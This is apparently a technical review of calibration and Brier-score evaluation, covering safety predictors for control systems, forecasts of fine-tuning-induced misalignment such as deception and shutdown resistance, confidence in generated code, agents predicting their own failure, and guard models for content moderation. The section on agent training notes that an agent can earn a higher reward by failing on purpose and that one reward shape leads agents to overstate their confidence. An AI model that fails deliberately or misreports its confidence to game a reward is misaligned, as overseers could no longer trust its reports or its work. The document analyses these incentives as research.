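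If these figures are accurate, Murphy's decomposition explains the difference in Brier score. The gap between a prediction and a frequency is at most 1, so squaring it cannot make it larger, and the reliability term cannot exceed the ECE for the same bins. The term is thus at most 0.0002 for the LSTM and 0.0008 for the VQ-Transformer. The uncertainty term is the same for both, assuming that they predicted the same test cases. Nearly all of the 0.1066 difference between their Brier scores must therefore come from resolution, if differences within bins count as resolution, as they do for Stephenson and colleagues. This means the VQ-Transformer is much better at distinguishing situations that end on the track from those that don't.

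The VQ-Transformer's labels are also better than the LSTM's, with an F1 score of 94.55% compared with 85.99%. F1 combines the share of "safe" labels that were correct with the share of safe cases that the predictor labeled "safe".

There is reason to doubt the LSTM's ECE, though. The 2023 version by Mao and colleagues lists the same ECE of 0.0002 for a composite LSTM at this horizon, and an average conformal bound of 0.132. In samples of 1,000, chance can add only about 0.03 to a bound, so the remaining 0.10 must be a real gap between predictions and frequencies in the validation data. An ECE calculated over those ten bins would be at least 0.10, 500 times the reported value. Wider bins could have hidden some of the gap.

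Bounds of that size would be consistent with a reliability term of roughly 0.01 to 0.02. Most of the 0.1066 would still be resolution, but the LSTM would be much less well calibrated than its ECE suggests.

### Scores that cannot belong together

In eight of the 144 pairs of scores that Mao and colleagues report, the Brier score is below the square of the ECE, which should be impossible.

| Case | Predictor | ECE | ECE squared | Brier score |
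|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole, 10 | Monolithic CNN | 0.1348 | 0.0182 | 0.0022 |
| Cart pole, 20 | Monolithic CNN | 0.4031 | 0.1625 | 0.0405 |
| Cart pole, 30 | Monolithic CNN | 0.7393 | 0.5466 | 0.1895 |
| Cart pole, 10 | Monolithic Transformer | 0.7341 | 0.5389 | 0.4970 |
| Cart pole, 20 | Composite LSTM | 0.4659 | 0.2171 | 0.1281 |
| Racing car, 180 | Composite Transformer | 0.5474 | 0.2996 | 0.2169 |
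| Donkey Car, 30 | Monolithic BiLSTM, recalibrated | 0.1286 | 0.0165 | 0.0042 |
| Donkey Car, 60 | Monolithic BiLSTM, recalibrated | 0.1521 | 0.0231 | 0.0186 |

(A CNN is a network for recognising images, and a BiLSTM is an LSTM that reads the sequence in both directions.)

In each of these pairs, at least one number is wrong or the two numbers describe different predictions. Several harmless explanations fail:

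- Brier's original formula doubles the score, so using it would have made violations less likely.
- Averaging over several controllers or runs preserves the inequality.
- Calculating the ECE from the confidence in the more likely label doesn't help either, because with two labels this leaves every squared difference unchanged.

The paper's definition of the bins appears to contain a slip. It compares the average probability with the share of cases *predicted* to be safe, while the algorithm uses the share that actually were safe. Even if the calculations had used the predicted share, the ECE could not have been 0.7393, because a probability is never more than 0.5 from its own rounded label.

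A more likely cause is that the newer table mixes results from different runs. It seems to combine old ECEs with new Brier scores for at least three of the racing car's networks: the monolithic CNN, the monolithic LSTM and the composite LSTM. All 18 of their ECEs, before and after recalibration, match the 2023 version to four decimal places, but the corresponding Brier scores all differ. If something similar happened elsewhere in the table, it could explain the eight impossible pairs. None of the pairs in the 2023 version breaks the rule.

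When a reported ECE and Brier score conflict, the results for labels can sometimes show which is wrong. At a horizon of 30, the cart pole's CNN labelled 34.39% of unsafe cases as safe, so it was right about 65.6% of them. Its F1 score of 95.21% means it was right about at least 90.9% of the safe cases. At least 65.6% of its labels were therefore correct, whatever the mix of cases. A correct label means that the probability was within 0.5 of the outcome, so the average distance was at most 1 − 0.656/2 = 0.672. The ECE can't exceed that average, so the reported 0.7393 is too high for the predictions behind these labels. The Brier score of 0.1895 is possible.

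For the monolithic Transformer on the cart pole at a horizon of 20, the reported Brier score before recalibration is 0.9131, which would mean that nearly every prediction was confidently wrong. But this network was right about at least 89% of safe cases and 66% of unsafe ones, so its Brier score can't be above 0.51. One possible cause is that someone scored the probability of "unsafe" against an outcome coded 1 for "safe", which would give a good predictor a score near 1. The inequality can expose some errors but not this one, because the reported Brier score and the ECE of 0.4201 satisfy it.

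Mao and colleagues don't discuss these conflicts, but they have released their code. Calculating both scores from one saved set of predictions would resolve most of the questions. Until someone does that, small differences between networks in the table deserve little weight. The VQ-Transformer's advantage over the composite LSTM is large, and the F1 scores support it.

### Choosing a recalibration method by its ECE

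Mao and colleagues try seven recalibration methods and keep the one with the lowest ECE. This is isotonic regression for the racing car and ENIR for the cart pole and the Donkey Car. ENIR combines several fits that can decrease slightly in places instead of always rising.

Selecting a recalibration method by ECE can favour one that discards information. Suppose a predictor gives 0.6 to half of the cases, of which 70% turn out safe, and 0.9 to the other half, of which 90% turn out safe. One method replaces both predictions with 0.80, for an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. Another replaces them with 0.71 and 0.91, for an ECE of 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.1501. The first method has the lower ECE, but it no longer distinguishes the safer half from the riskier one. In practice, wide bins can have this effect, as can isotonic regression where it merges neighbouring predictions.

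The choice also depends on the data used to calculate the ECE. If the methods are fitted and compared on the same calibration set, isotonic regression has an unfair advantage over less flexible methods such as temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number. With 60,000 cases the advantage is probably small, but it could matter for the Donkey Car.

Selecting a method by its Brier score on separate data would avoid both problems. All seven methods would predict the same cases, so the uncertainty term would cancel when their scores were compared, and any resolution a method gave up to gain calibration would worsen its score.

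### Training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases

The mix of safe and unsafe cases changes with the horizon. To keep one label from dominating, Mao and colleagues resample the training data to contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. A network trained on such data learns probabilities that reflect a 50% rate of unsafe cases.

The racing car's test data contained more safe cases than unsafe ones. At a horizon of 60, the VQ-Transformer labelled 18.18% of unsafe cases as safe. With that error rate and an even split of safe and unsafe cases, its F1 score could have been at most 2/(2 + 0.1818), or 91.7%, even if it had labelled every safe case correctly. The reported score of 94.55% is possible only if at least 61% of the test cases were safe.

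The size of the distortion follows from the odds, meaning the chance of safety divided by the chance of a violation. If a share s of real cases is safe, balancing the data changes the odds to

balanced odds = real odds × (1 − s)/s.

Suppose 90% of real cases are safe, so that balancing divides the odds of safety by 9. A situation with a 99% chance of safety has odds of 99 to 1, which become 11 to 1, and the network learns a probability of 91.7%. A 90% chance of safety becomes 50%. The risk of a violation therefore rises from 1% to 8.3% in the first case and from 10% to 50% in the second.

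Balancing the training data damages reliability but not resolution, because the order of the predictions stays the same. After balanced training, a predictor that can't tell one situation from another would predict 0.5 for every case. If 90% of cases are safe, its Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.16 is the reliability term. Recalibration on data with the real mix of safe and unsafe cases removes that term and leaves a score of 0.09. Part of a large improvement from recalibration may therefore only undo the effect of balancing on the probabilities.

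Some of the seven methods can't correct odds that are off by a constant factor. Temperature scaling only moves probabilities toward or away from 50%, so if the network predicts 50% when the true chance is 90%, the prediction stays at 50%. Logistic calibration can correct this error because it can also multiply the odds by a constant.

Balancing makes every predicted chance of safety too low when most real cases are safe, but it was not the only source of miscalibration. Mao and colleagues found that, at a horizon of 100, the racing car's CNN gave probabilities that were too low below 0.5 and too high above it, which is overconfidence.

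In 2023, Mao and colleagues balanced the test data as well as the training data, so half the cases were safe and half were unsafe. Scores from such data describe performance on that artificial mix, where the uncertainty term is always 0.25. A predictor that is perfectly calibrated on the balanced data can still assign a 50% chance of safety to situations that are safe 90% of the time on the road. The 2025 version mentions balancing only the training data.

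Real base rates also change, for example when the car moves to a track with more bends. If only the frequency of unsafe situations changes, the operator can correct the odds with the same kind of formula. If the new bends also look different in the camera images, the operator needs outcomes from the new track to recalibrate the predictor.

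## Predicting failures of language models from their training data and their own confidence

Mao and colleagues predicted the behaviour of finished systems, but with language models, prediction can begin before the system exists. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict how fine-tuning (further training on a particular dataset) will change a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning can have effects well beyond the subject of the data. For example, a model that learns to flatter people who ask for business advice may also become more deceptive. Developers usually discover these effects by testing the model afterwards, but a good forecast would let them fix the data before training.

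Chen and colleagues predict harmful behaviour. Two other studies use the Brier score to evaluate predictions of task failure, such as code that doesn't pass its tests. A model can fail at a task without doing harm, or succeed at a harmful task, so results about one kind of failure may not apply to the other.

### How fine-tuning results become yes-or-no outcomes

Each case in the study combines a model, a dataset of 1,000 examples and one of 16 failure modes, such as deception, resisting shutdown or sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). To measure a failure mode, Chen and colleagues use 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer among four. The model answers every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after it. The outcome is 1 if the share of misaligned answers rises enough to meet two conditions:

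- The rise is statistically significant at the 5% level when each question's results before and after fine-tuning are compared.
- The average rise is larger than harmless fine-tuning would normally cause in the same model. To find this threshold, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on six sets of factual questions and answers, and aimed for no more than 5% of such harmless cases to count as failures.

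The second condition matters because, with 200 questions, a rise of half a percentage point can be statistically significant. An outcome of 1 therefore means that a model chooses misaligned answers more often than before, though it may still choose them rarely. The outcomes also contain some noise. Chen and colleagues estimate that resampling the answers would change about 2% of all outcomes and 6% of the 1s. They describe the questions as a proxy for how a model behaves in open-ended conversation, which they don't measure directly.

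The test set has 426 cases, all involving models and datasets that the trained forecasters had not learned from. The five test models are also more capable than the 12 used for training. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 cases, a base rate of 22.3%.

### The forecasting methods

In the simplest method, "vanilla forecasting", a language model reads a description of the case and 100 examples from the dataset, then predicts the probability of failure. Chen and colleagues tried this with 17 leading models and got AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen non-failure, so guessing gives 0.5. When the target model forecast its own behaviour, the AUROC was 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

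Another method also shows the forecaster what happened when weaker models were fine-tuned on the same data. This raised the AUROCs of three leading models from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, but it requires fine-tuning the weaker models first.

Chen and colleagues' own method, the "decomposed forecaster", combines four numbers by logistic regression:

- how often the failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
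- a rating, by language models that read the dataset, of how coherently it pushes towards that failure mode
- the dataset's highest such rating for any failure mode, as a sign of general corruption
- how often the target model chose the misaligned answer before fine-tuning.

They fitted the regression to past cases with known outcomes. They also gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and asked it for a probability. Finally, they fine-tuned Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines, to make these forecasts.

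### Choosing between 0.25 and the base rate

Chen and colleagues give 0.25, the score for always predicting 0.5, as the reference Brier score. On their test set, always predicting the base rate of 22.3% would score better, at 0.173. Even always predicting a 0% chance of failure would score 0.223, which is better than 0.25.

The table shows how much each method improves on the two references. The last column is the Brier skill score.

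| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Improvement on 0.25 | Improvement on base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 | 46% | 23% |
| Past rate of each failure mode | 0.713 | 0.153 | 39% | 12% |
| Inkling, fine-tuned on outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 | 34% | 5% |
| Inkling, fine-tuned on its own reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 | 29% | −2% |
| Inkling, no fine-tuning | 0.553 | 0.190 | 24% | −10% |
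| GPT-5.6 Sol with the four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 | 18% | −19% |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0.223 | 11% | −29% |

The methods rank in the same order with either reference, because they all predict the same cases. The main conclusion, that the decomposed forecaster is the best, therefore still holds, although its improvement over the base rate is only half as large as its improvement over 0.25. Every method in the table beats 0.25, but only the first three also beat the base rate.

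The leading models with the vanilla prompt probably don't beat the base rate either. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11 to 0.12, so their reliability term is at least 0.012, and their resolution would have to be larger than that to beat the base rate. The fine-tuned Inkling ranked cases better than any of them, but it beat the base rate by only 0.008.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result with the four numbers shows why AUROC and the Brier score can disagree. It ranked the cases almost as well as the decomposed forecaster, but its probabilities were worse than always stating the base rate. If the two forecasters had about the same resolution, GPT-5.6 Sol's reliability term would be at least 0.07, which corresponds to a typical error of 27 percentage points. Recalibration on past cases could remove much of that error. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the fitted regression, rather than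 the four numbers alone, makes the forecasts calibrated.

#### Knowing the base rate in advance

The 22.3% base rate comes from the test outcomes, so no forecaster could have known it exactly, but one with access to past cases could have come close. The failure emerged in 24.6% of the 2,336 cases used to fit the regression, and always predicting 24.6% would have scored 0.174 on the test set. The base rate is therefore a fair reference for methods that learn from past outcomes.

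Comparison with the base rate puts a language model at a disadvantage if it gets only the vanilla prompt, which explains the rule for counting failures but doesn't say how often they occur. The model might score worse than the base rate because its predictions don't separate failures from successes, or because they are too high or too low on average. A score of 0.25 would be the right reference only for a user who had no idea how common failures were and would otherwise have predicted 0.5 every time.

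The base rate also depends on how researchers choose the cases. This benchmark contains datasets designed to cause failures, harmless datasets, and ordinary training data with varying amounts of bad examples mixed in. A developer who uses mostly clean data might see failures in 5% of cases. Always predicting 24.6% would then give a Brier score of 0.086, which is worse than the 0.0475 from always predicting 5%.

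Using an individual Brier score of 0.25 as a cutoff caused another problem when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Inkling on its own reasoning. For each past case, Inkling wrote up to 20 lines of reasoning, each ending in a forecast. They trained it on the one whose forecast came closest to the outcome, but only if it scored below 0.25, which requires a forecast on the correct side of 0.5. A forecast of 0.3 may be excellent even if the case turns out to be a failure, but it would score 0.49 and be excluded. Reasoning met the cutoff for 87% of the non-failures and only 34% of the failures. Failures therefore made up 12% of the training material, about half their real share, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge would lead the model to underestimate risks.

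#### When the base rate changes

Chen and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the exact definition of a failure. When they required a rise of at least two percentage points, the number of failures fell from 95 to 81 and the decomposed forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.134 to 0.118. In another check, they removed a dataset they had used both to set the thresholds and to test the forecasters. Removing it lowered some thresholds, raised the number of failures to 103, and worsened the Brier score to 0.140.

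| Definition | Failures | Brier score | Score for stating the base rate | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 0.134 | 0.173 | 22.7% |
| Rise of at least 2 points | 81 | 0.118 | 0.154 | 23.4% |
| New thresholds | 103 | 0.140 | 0.183 | 23.6% |

The skill score hardly changes. Most of the movement in the Brier score comes from the uncertainty term.

The same effect makes scores from different subsets hard to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol with the vanilla prompt got a Brier score of 0.083 on 136 of the test cases, while the decomposed forecaster got 0.134 on all 426. The lower score doesn't by itself show better forecasting, because the 136 cases come from only two datasets, one of which consists of harmless health questions. If 9% of the 136 cases were failures, always predicting 9% would score about 0.082.

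*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) compares predictions of task failure for different language models. The models answer different shares of questions correctly, so the Brier scores of their predictors are on different scales. The paper therefore also reports Winkler's score, a transformed Brier score that is 0 for always predicting a model's average success rate and 1 for perfect predictions.

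#### What the decomposed forecaster distinguishes

A single base rate is still a weak reference, because some failure modes are much more common than others. Predicting each failure mode's past rate gives a Brier score of 0.153, and the decomposed forecaster's score is 12% lower. Without the dataset ratings, the regression scores 0.148, so reading the data lowers the score by only about 0.014.

Reading the data helps more when choosing between datasets. When Chen and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each failure mode, past rates alone gave 0.5, because a failure mode's past rate is the same for every dataset. Adding the target model's original answers raised the AUROC to 0.70, and adding the ratings raised it to 0.79.

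The forecaster is less useful for choosing between models, because three of its four numbers are the same for every model and the fourth has little effect. Chen and colleagues describe the forecaster as mainly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is.

The results are also less certain than they would be with 426 independent cases. The cases come from only 27 combinations of a model and a dataset, each tested for 15 or 16 failure modes, and a bad dataset tends to cause many failures at once. The published standard error for the AUROC, about 0.027, is calculated as if the cases were independent. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with 200 random choices of test models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

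### Confidence in generated code

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and these probabilities might show when it is likely to be wrong. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tests this on failures in programming tasks. The paper records the outcome as 1 if a program passes its tests, so the predicted probabilities are chances of success.

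A token's probability is how likely the model was to write it, not the chance that the finished program works. In one example, the model was about equally confident in a correct program that compares every pair of items in a list and an incorrect one that compares only neighbouring items.

Rathnasuriya and Yang used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They calculated four measures of confidence for each program:

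- the average probability of its tokens
- the average probability of the least confident 10% of its tokens
- the average entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens
- the average entropy of the 10% of tokens where it was highest.

The first two are already between 0 and 1. The formula e^(−H) converts an entropy H to the same range, so lower entropy gives a higher predicted chance of success.

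They then recalibrated each measure with isotonic regression and with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to convert the measure into a chance of passing the tests. For both methods, they split the programs into five parts and corrected each part using a fit to the other four, so no program's own result affected its prediction.

The table shows the results of Platt scaling for the average token probability on two sets of programming tasks, MBPP+ and the harder BigCodeBench.

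| Model and tasks | Pass rate | Brier score before | Brier score after | Brier skill score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, MBPP+ | 46.0% | 0.459 | 0.248 | 0.1% |
| QwenCoder, MBPP+ | 65.9% | 0.273 | 0.223 | 1.0% |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 6.6% | 0.856 | 0.061 | 0.1% |
| QwenCoder, BigCodeBench | 8.2% | 0.781 | 0.075 | 0.3% |

CodeLlama's Brier score on BigCodeBench fell by 93%, but its recalibrated predictions were barely better than saying 6.6% for every program. Its original average confidence was 95.5%. Always saying 95.5% would have scored

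(0.955 − 0.066)² + 0.066 × 0.934 ≈ 0.852,

which is almost the same as the actual score of 0.856. Nearly all of the original error therefore came from stating a chance of success that was far too high for the whole set. Recalibration fixed this and left a score almost equal to the uncertainty term.

In Murphy's terms, recalibration greatly improved reliability, but resolution was very low from the start. On MBPP+, CodeLlama's average confidence was 92.5% for programs that passed and 91.9% for those that failed. No correction of the probabilities can separate two groups that overlap so much. The highest skill score across all models, measures and corrections was 4.1%, for QwenCoder's least confident tokens on MBPP+.

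Other measures of uncertainty didn't help much. Rathnasuriya and Yang calculated 17 measures from the generated programs, including disagreement between repeated answers and another model's judgement. The best AUROC for each model and set of tasks was between 0.60 and 0.70, and no measure was consistently the best.

On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama and QwenCoder were more confident when their programs failed than when they passed. The average probability of CodeLlama's least confident tokens was 73% in failing programs and 60% in passing ones. Platt scaling can fit a downward-sloping curve to this kind of reversal, and it reached a skill score of 1.7%. Isotonic regression scored −0.1%, probably because the usual version cannot lower the predicted chance of passing as confidence rises.

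#### How a small skill score can still matter

Confidence can be informative even when the Brier skill score is near zero. Among the tenth of MBPP+ programs in which CodeLlama was most confident, 66% passed, compared with 46% overall. This group adds only 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004 to resolution, which raises the skill score by less than 0.02. Someone who needed just a few programs could still benefit from choosing those in which the model was most confident.

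The same policy would fail on other tasks. On BigCodeBench, none of the most confident tenth of programs from CodeLlama or QwenCoder passed. On MBPP+, choosing the most confident tenth of OpenCoder's programs left the pass rate at 71%.

Recalibrated probabilities can also become wrong when the tasks change. If someone had recalibrated CodeLlama on MBPP+ and given every program a probability of about 46%, using that probability on BigCodeBench would give a Brier score of 0.217 instead of 0.061. Rathnasuriya and Yang advise developers to re-evaluate confidence thresholds for every new setting.

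### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Recalibration corrects the probabilities a model already gives, whereas training can teach it to give more informative ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tests this with agents on multi-step tasks. The outcome here is also task failure, with success coded as 1.

The main experiment uses Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At each step, the model chooses an action and states its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. Even a correct early action should therefore get a low confidence if the attempt is likely to fail later.

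During training, the agent makes six attempts at each task. The result of an attempt becomes the outcome Y for all of its steps. If the agent states confidence c at a step, it receives the reward

1 − (c − Y)².

This is 1 minus the squared difference used in the Brier score, so higher is better. The agent also receives a reward for succeeding and a small one for stating its confidence in the right format. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat what earned more than the average reward across the six attempts.

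#### Why the agent also needs a reward for success

The Brier score is strictly proper for a forecaster who can't influence the event, but an agent can influence whether it succeeds. If an agent has a probability q of success and reports it honestly, its expected reward from the formula above is 1 − q(1 − q). With a 20% chance of success, this is 0.84, but the agent could get the full reward of 1 by failing on purpose and predicting failure. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a language model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

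An equally weighted reward for success removes this incentive. The expected total becomes

q + 1 − q(1 − q) = 1 + q²,

which always increases with q. In the experiment, the success rate stayed about the same, at 20.1% before training and between 18.9% and 20.3% after it.

#### A reward that encourages overstatement

Hathidara trained four versions of the agent with slightly different rewards. Two of them include an extra term, 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest at c = 0.5 and keeps the agent from always stating 0 or 1. With this term added to the ordinary Brier reward, honesty is no longer the best policy. If the true probability of success is p, the best confidence to state is

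c = (p + 0.2)/1.4.

An agent that is certain to fail should then report 14% confidence, and one with a 5.7% chance of success should report 18%. The version trained with this reward did overstate its chances, with an average confidence of 16% when only about 5% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. The two versions trained with a different extra term, which rewards differences from the average confidence for the same task, averaged about 8% confidence and had an ECE about half as large.

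#### Calibration compared with ranking

The table shows results on 128 new tasks. The ranges cover the four trained versions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| AUROC, all steps | 0.740 | 0.742 to 0.799 |
| ECE, first three steps | 0.277 | 0.051 to 0.133 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.229 | 0.137 to 0.157 |
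| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| AUROC within the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |

Training improved calibration much more than ranking. Before training, the agent's average confidence was 47.5%, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. Correcting this average alone would account for about 0.17 of the roughly 0.20 drop in the Brier score. Hathidara also notes that much of the drop comes from learning the base rate.

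The scores over all steps don't show that the trained agents beat the base rate. Between 4.6% and 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, depending on the agent, so always predicting the base rate would give a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the agents' scores.

Successful steps are so rare because failed attempts usually last longer and so contribute more steps. This also distorts the AUROC over all steps. A predictor that lowers its confidence as the step number rises, and ignores everything else, gets 0.817, better than any of the trained agents.

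The first three steps give a fairer test because attempts can't differ much in length by then. About 20% of these steps belong to successful attempts. With each version's success rate as the base rate, the Brier skill score rises from −43% before training to between 3% and 12% after it, so the trained agents have modest skill. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share belonging to successful attempts rises from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

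A control agent rewarded only for success and correct format showed almost no change in calibration or ranking, so the gains come from the rewards for accurate confidence. But the experiment doesn't include the untrained agent with recalibrated confidence. The untrained agent already had an AUROC of 0.689 in the first three steps, and recalibrating its confidence on past attempts might have produced much of the improvement in Brier score without further training.

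Training did help at the first step, where recalibration would have helped little. In a test on 64 tasks in which the untrained agent always chose its most likely output, it stated a confidence of exactly 50% at this step every time. Across the main test tasks, training raised the first-step AUROC from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700.

The agents mainly learned which tasks they were likely to fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC in the first three steps did not clearly improve. An operator could use the trained agent's confidence to decide which tasks to give to a person, but it would help much less in deciding which of several attempts at one task to stop.

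In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training did improve the ranking of attempts at the same task during the first three steps. The paired gain in AUROC was 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.13. Hathidara could not tell whether the confidence reward caused this gain or the agent had simply become better at stating its confidence in the required format.

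## Guard models that estimate whether a response is harmful

No pass-or-fail test, like those used for software, settles whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Companies often leave that judgement to a guard model, a language model trained to check another model's inputs and outputs. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) distinguishes prompt classification, in which the guard model is given only the user's request, from response classification, in which it is given both the request and the answer. The operator shows the answer, blocks it or refers it to a person, depending on the result.

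### From a verdict to a probability

Guards usually reply with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gets a probability by rescaling the probabilities that the guard assigned to the possible verdicts so that they add up to 1. If a guard gives 0.27 to "unsafe", 0.63 to "safe" and the rest to other words, its predicted probability of harm is 0.27/0.90 = 0.30.

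Probability estimates work poorly for guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that one such guard put 99.8% of its probabilities at 0 or 1, presumably because the reasoning had already settled the verdict. The Brier score of such a guard nearly equals its share of wrong verdicts, since almost every squared difference between probability and outcome is 0 or 1. The operator also can't usefully adjust the guard's threshold. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. By contrast, a guard that gave only a label had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

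*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports average scores for eleven existing guards on seven benchmarks. Here are four of them. Lower values are better in every column.

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |

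Qwen3Guard has a better Brier score than ShieldGemma but a worse ECE. Llama Guard 4's Brier score is only slightly worse than ShieldGemma's, while its logarithmic score is four times as high. A few confident mistakes could explain this, because the logarithmic score penalises them without limit. The scores are also averages over benchmarks with different base rates. One benchmark has only harmless prompts, so a guard that always predicted 0 would score perfectly on it.

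### What the score measures when labels are wrong or disputed

The "outcome" in these scores is a label from a person or another model. The four benchmarks that Lamb and colleagues use apply different rules for an "unsafe" label:

- Egida: at least three of five annotators call the answer unsafe.
- OpenAI Moderation: a prompt has at least one of eight flags, such as violence or self-harm. There are no answers.
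- Aegis 2.0: the prompt or the answer is unsafe.
- BeaverTails: the answer is unsafe, whatever the prompt.

Suppose a user asks how to make a bomb and the chatbot refuses. Under Aegis's rule, the conversation is labeled unsafe because of the prompt, while under BeaverTails' rule it is labeled safe if annotators accept the refusal. If a guard predicts a 0.1 probability that the conversation is unsafe, its squared error is 0.81 under the first rule and 0.01 under the second.

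A labeller can also apply the rule wrongly. Let h be the probability that an answer is really harmful. If the labeller marks a share t of harmful answers and a share e of harmless ones as unsafe, the probability of an "unsafe" label is

th + e(1 − h).

The Brier score rewards a guard for stating this probability instead of h. The two can be far apart. Huang and colleagues compared several model judges with a dataset's own annotations for 1,000 answers. GPT-5 labeled as unsafe 99.6% of the answers annotated as unsafe and 41.4% of those annotated as safe. If the annotations are right and GPT-5's error rate is the same for every answer within each group, an answer with a 10% chance of being harmful has a 47% chance of getting an "unsafe" label from GPT-5. To be calibrated to GPT-5's labels, a guard would then have to output 47% for such answers instead of 10%.

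The three general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues tested disagreed with the annotations on 20% to 26% of answers. CalibEval, a judge they trained, disagreed on 6%. It flagged 94.4% of the answers annotated as unsafe and 5.8% of those annotated as safe. At those rates, it would flag an answer with a 10% chance of being unsafe about 15% of the time. But agreement with one dataset's annotators doesn't show which judge is right about harm.

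Random labelling mistakes can even give the better guard a worse Brier score. Suppose a set of answers is entirely harmless, but annotators mistakenly mark 10% of them as unsafe. A guard that always outputs 0 gets a Brier score of 0.10, while one that always outputs 0.1 gets 0.09. Scoring more answers would not fix this, because the second guard predicts the annotators' labels better.

Another problem arises when people disagree about whether an answer is unsafe, because the probability of a majority "unsafe" label can differ from the share of people who would call the answer unsafe. If that share is 20%, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators will call the answer unsafe only about 6% of the time. If it is 60%, a majority will do so about 68% of the time. A guard scored on majority votes should therefore predict 6% or 68% in these cases, and readers should not treat its predictions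 as estimates of how many users would object.

*Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns image generators, separates two such quantities. The paper applies a threshold to a similarity score to get an automatic verdict, and uses the frequency of these verdicts to describe a generator's behaviour. It separately recalibrates the same score into the probability that a human annotator would apply the label. It computes the Brier score only for this probability, on examples that people labelled.

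### An upper bound on the score for future cases

A guard can get a low Brier score on its training cases by memorising them. Lamb and colleagues use a method called PAC-Bayes to calculate how high the score could be on new cases. They apply it to Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and to Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion.

Allowing each guard to change very little limits memorisation. The original guard stays fixed, and training adjusts only a small set of added numbers. For Llama Guard 3 8B, this can be one number for each of its 32 layers. At 2 bits each, these numbers take 64 bits, and a shared scale adds 16, for a total of 80. Eighty bits can't record the labels of thousands of cases, so if an adjustment this small fits them well, it has probably picked up a real pattern.

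Let s be the Brier score on the n training cases and B the expected score on new ones. Lamb and colleagues prove a bound equivalent to the following, which holds with 95% confidence:

s ln(s/B) + (1 − s) ln[(1 − s)/(1 − B)] ≤ {K ln 2 + ln[(2 + √(2n))/0.05]} / n.

The left side measures how far B is from s, and the bound is the largest B above s that satisfies the inequality. K is the length of the adjustment in bits, plus a few bits to record that length. An 80-bit adjustment has a K of 91. If its training score is 0.12, the bound is 0.30 with 792 cases and 0.127 with 300,567. The adjustments in the experiments need additional bits, for example to record the random seed.

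The table shows results for Qwen3Guard 0.6B, the smallest of the five guards, which has the lowest bound on every benchmark. The last column is for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adjusts many more parameters.

| Benchmark | Training cases | Test score | Bound | Test score with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.125 | 0.307 | 0.080 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.112 | 0.217 | 0.086 |
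| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 0.120 | 0.142 | 0.087 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.122 | 0.129 | 0.103 |

On the two large benchmarks, the bound is close to the test score. LoRA's test scores are better on all four benchmarks, but its adjustments are so long that its bound is always 1, which guarantees nothing. An operator who wants this kind of guarantee has to accept a somewhat worse guard.

Lamb and colleagues call a bound "non-vacuous" if it is below 1. This is a low standard for a Brier score, because always predicting 0.5 guarantees a score of 0.25 without any data. On Egida, all five guards have bounds above 0.25, ranging from 0.307 to 0.337. One of the five bounds on OpenAI Moderation is also above 0.25, and the other 14 bounds are below it.

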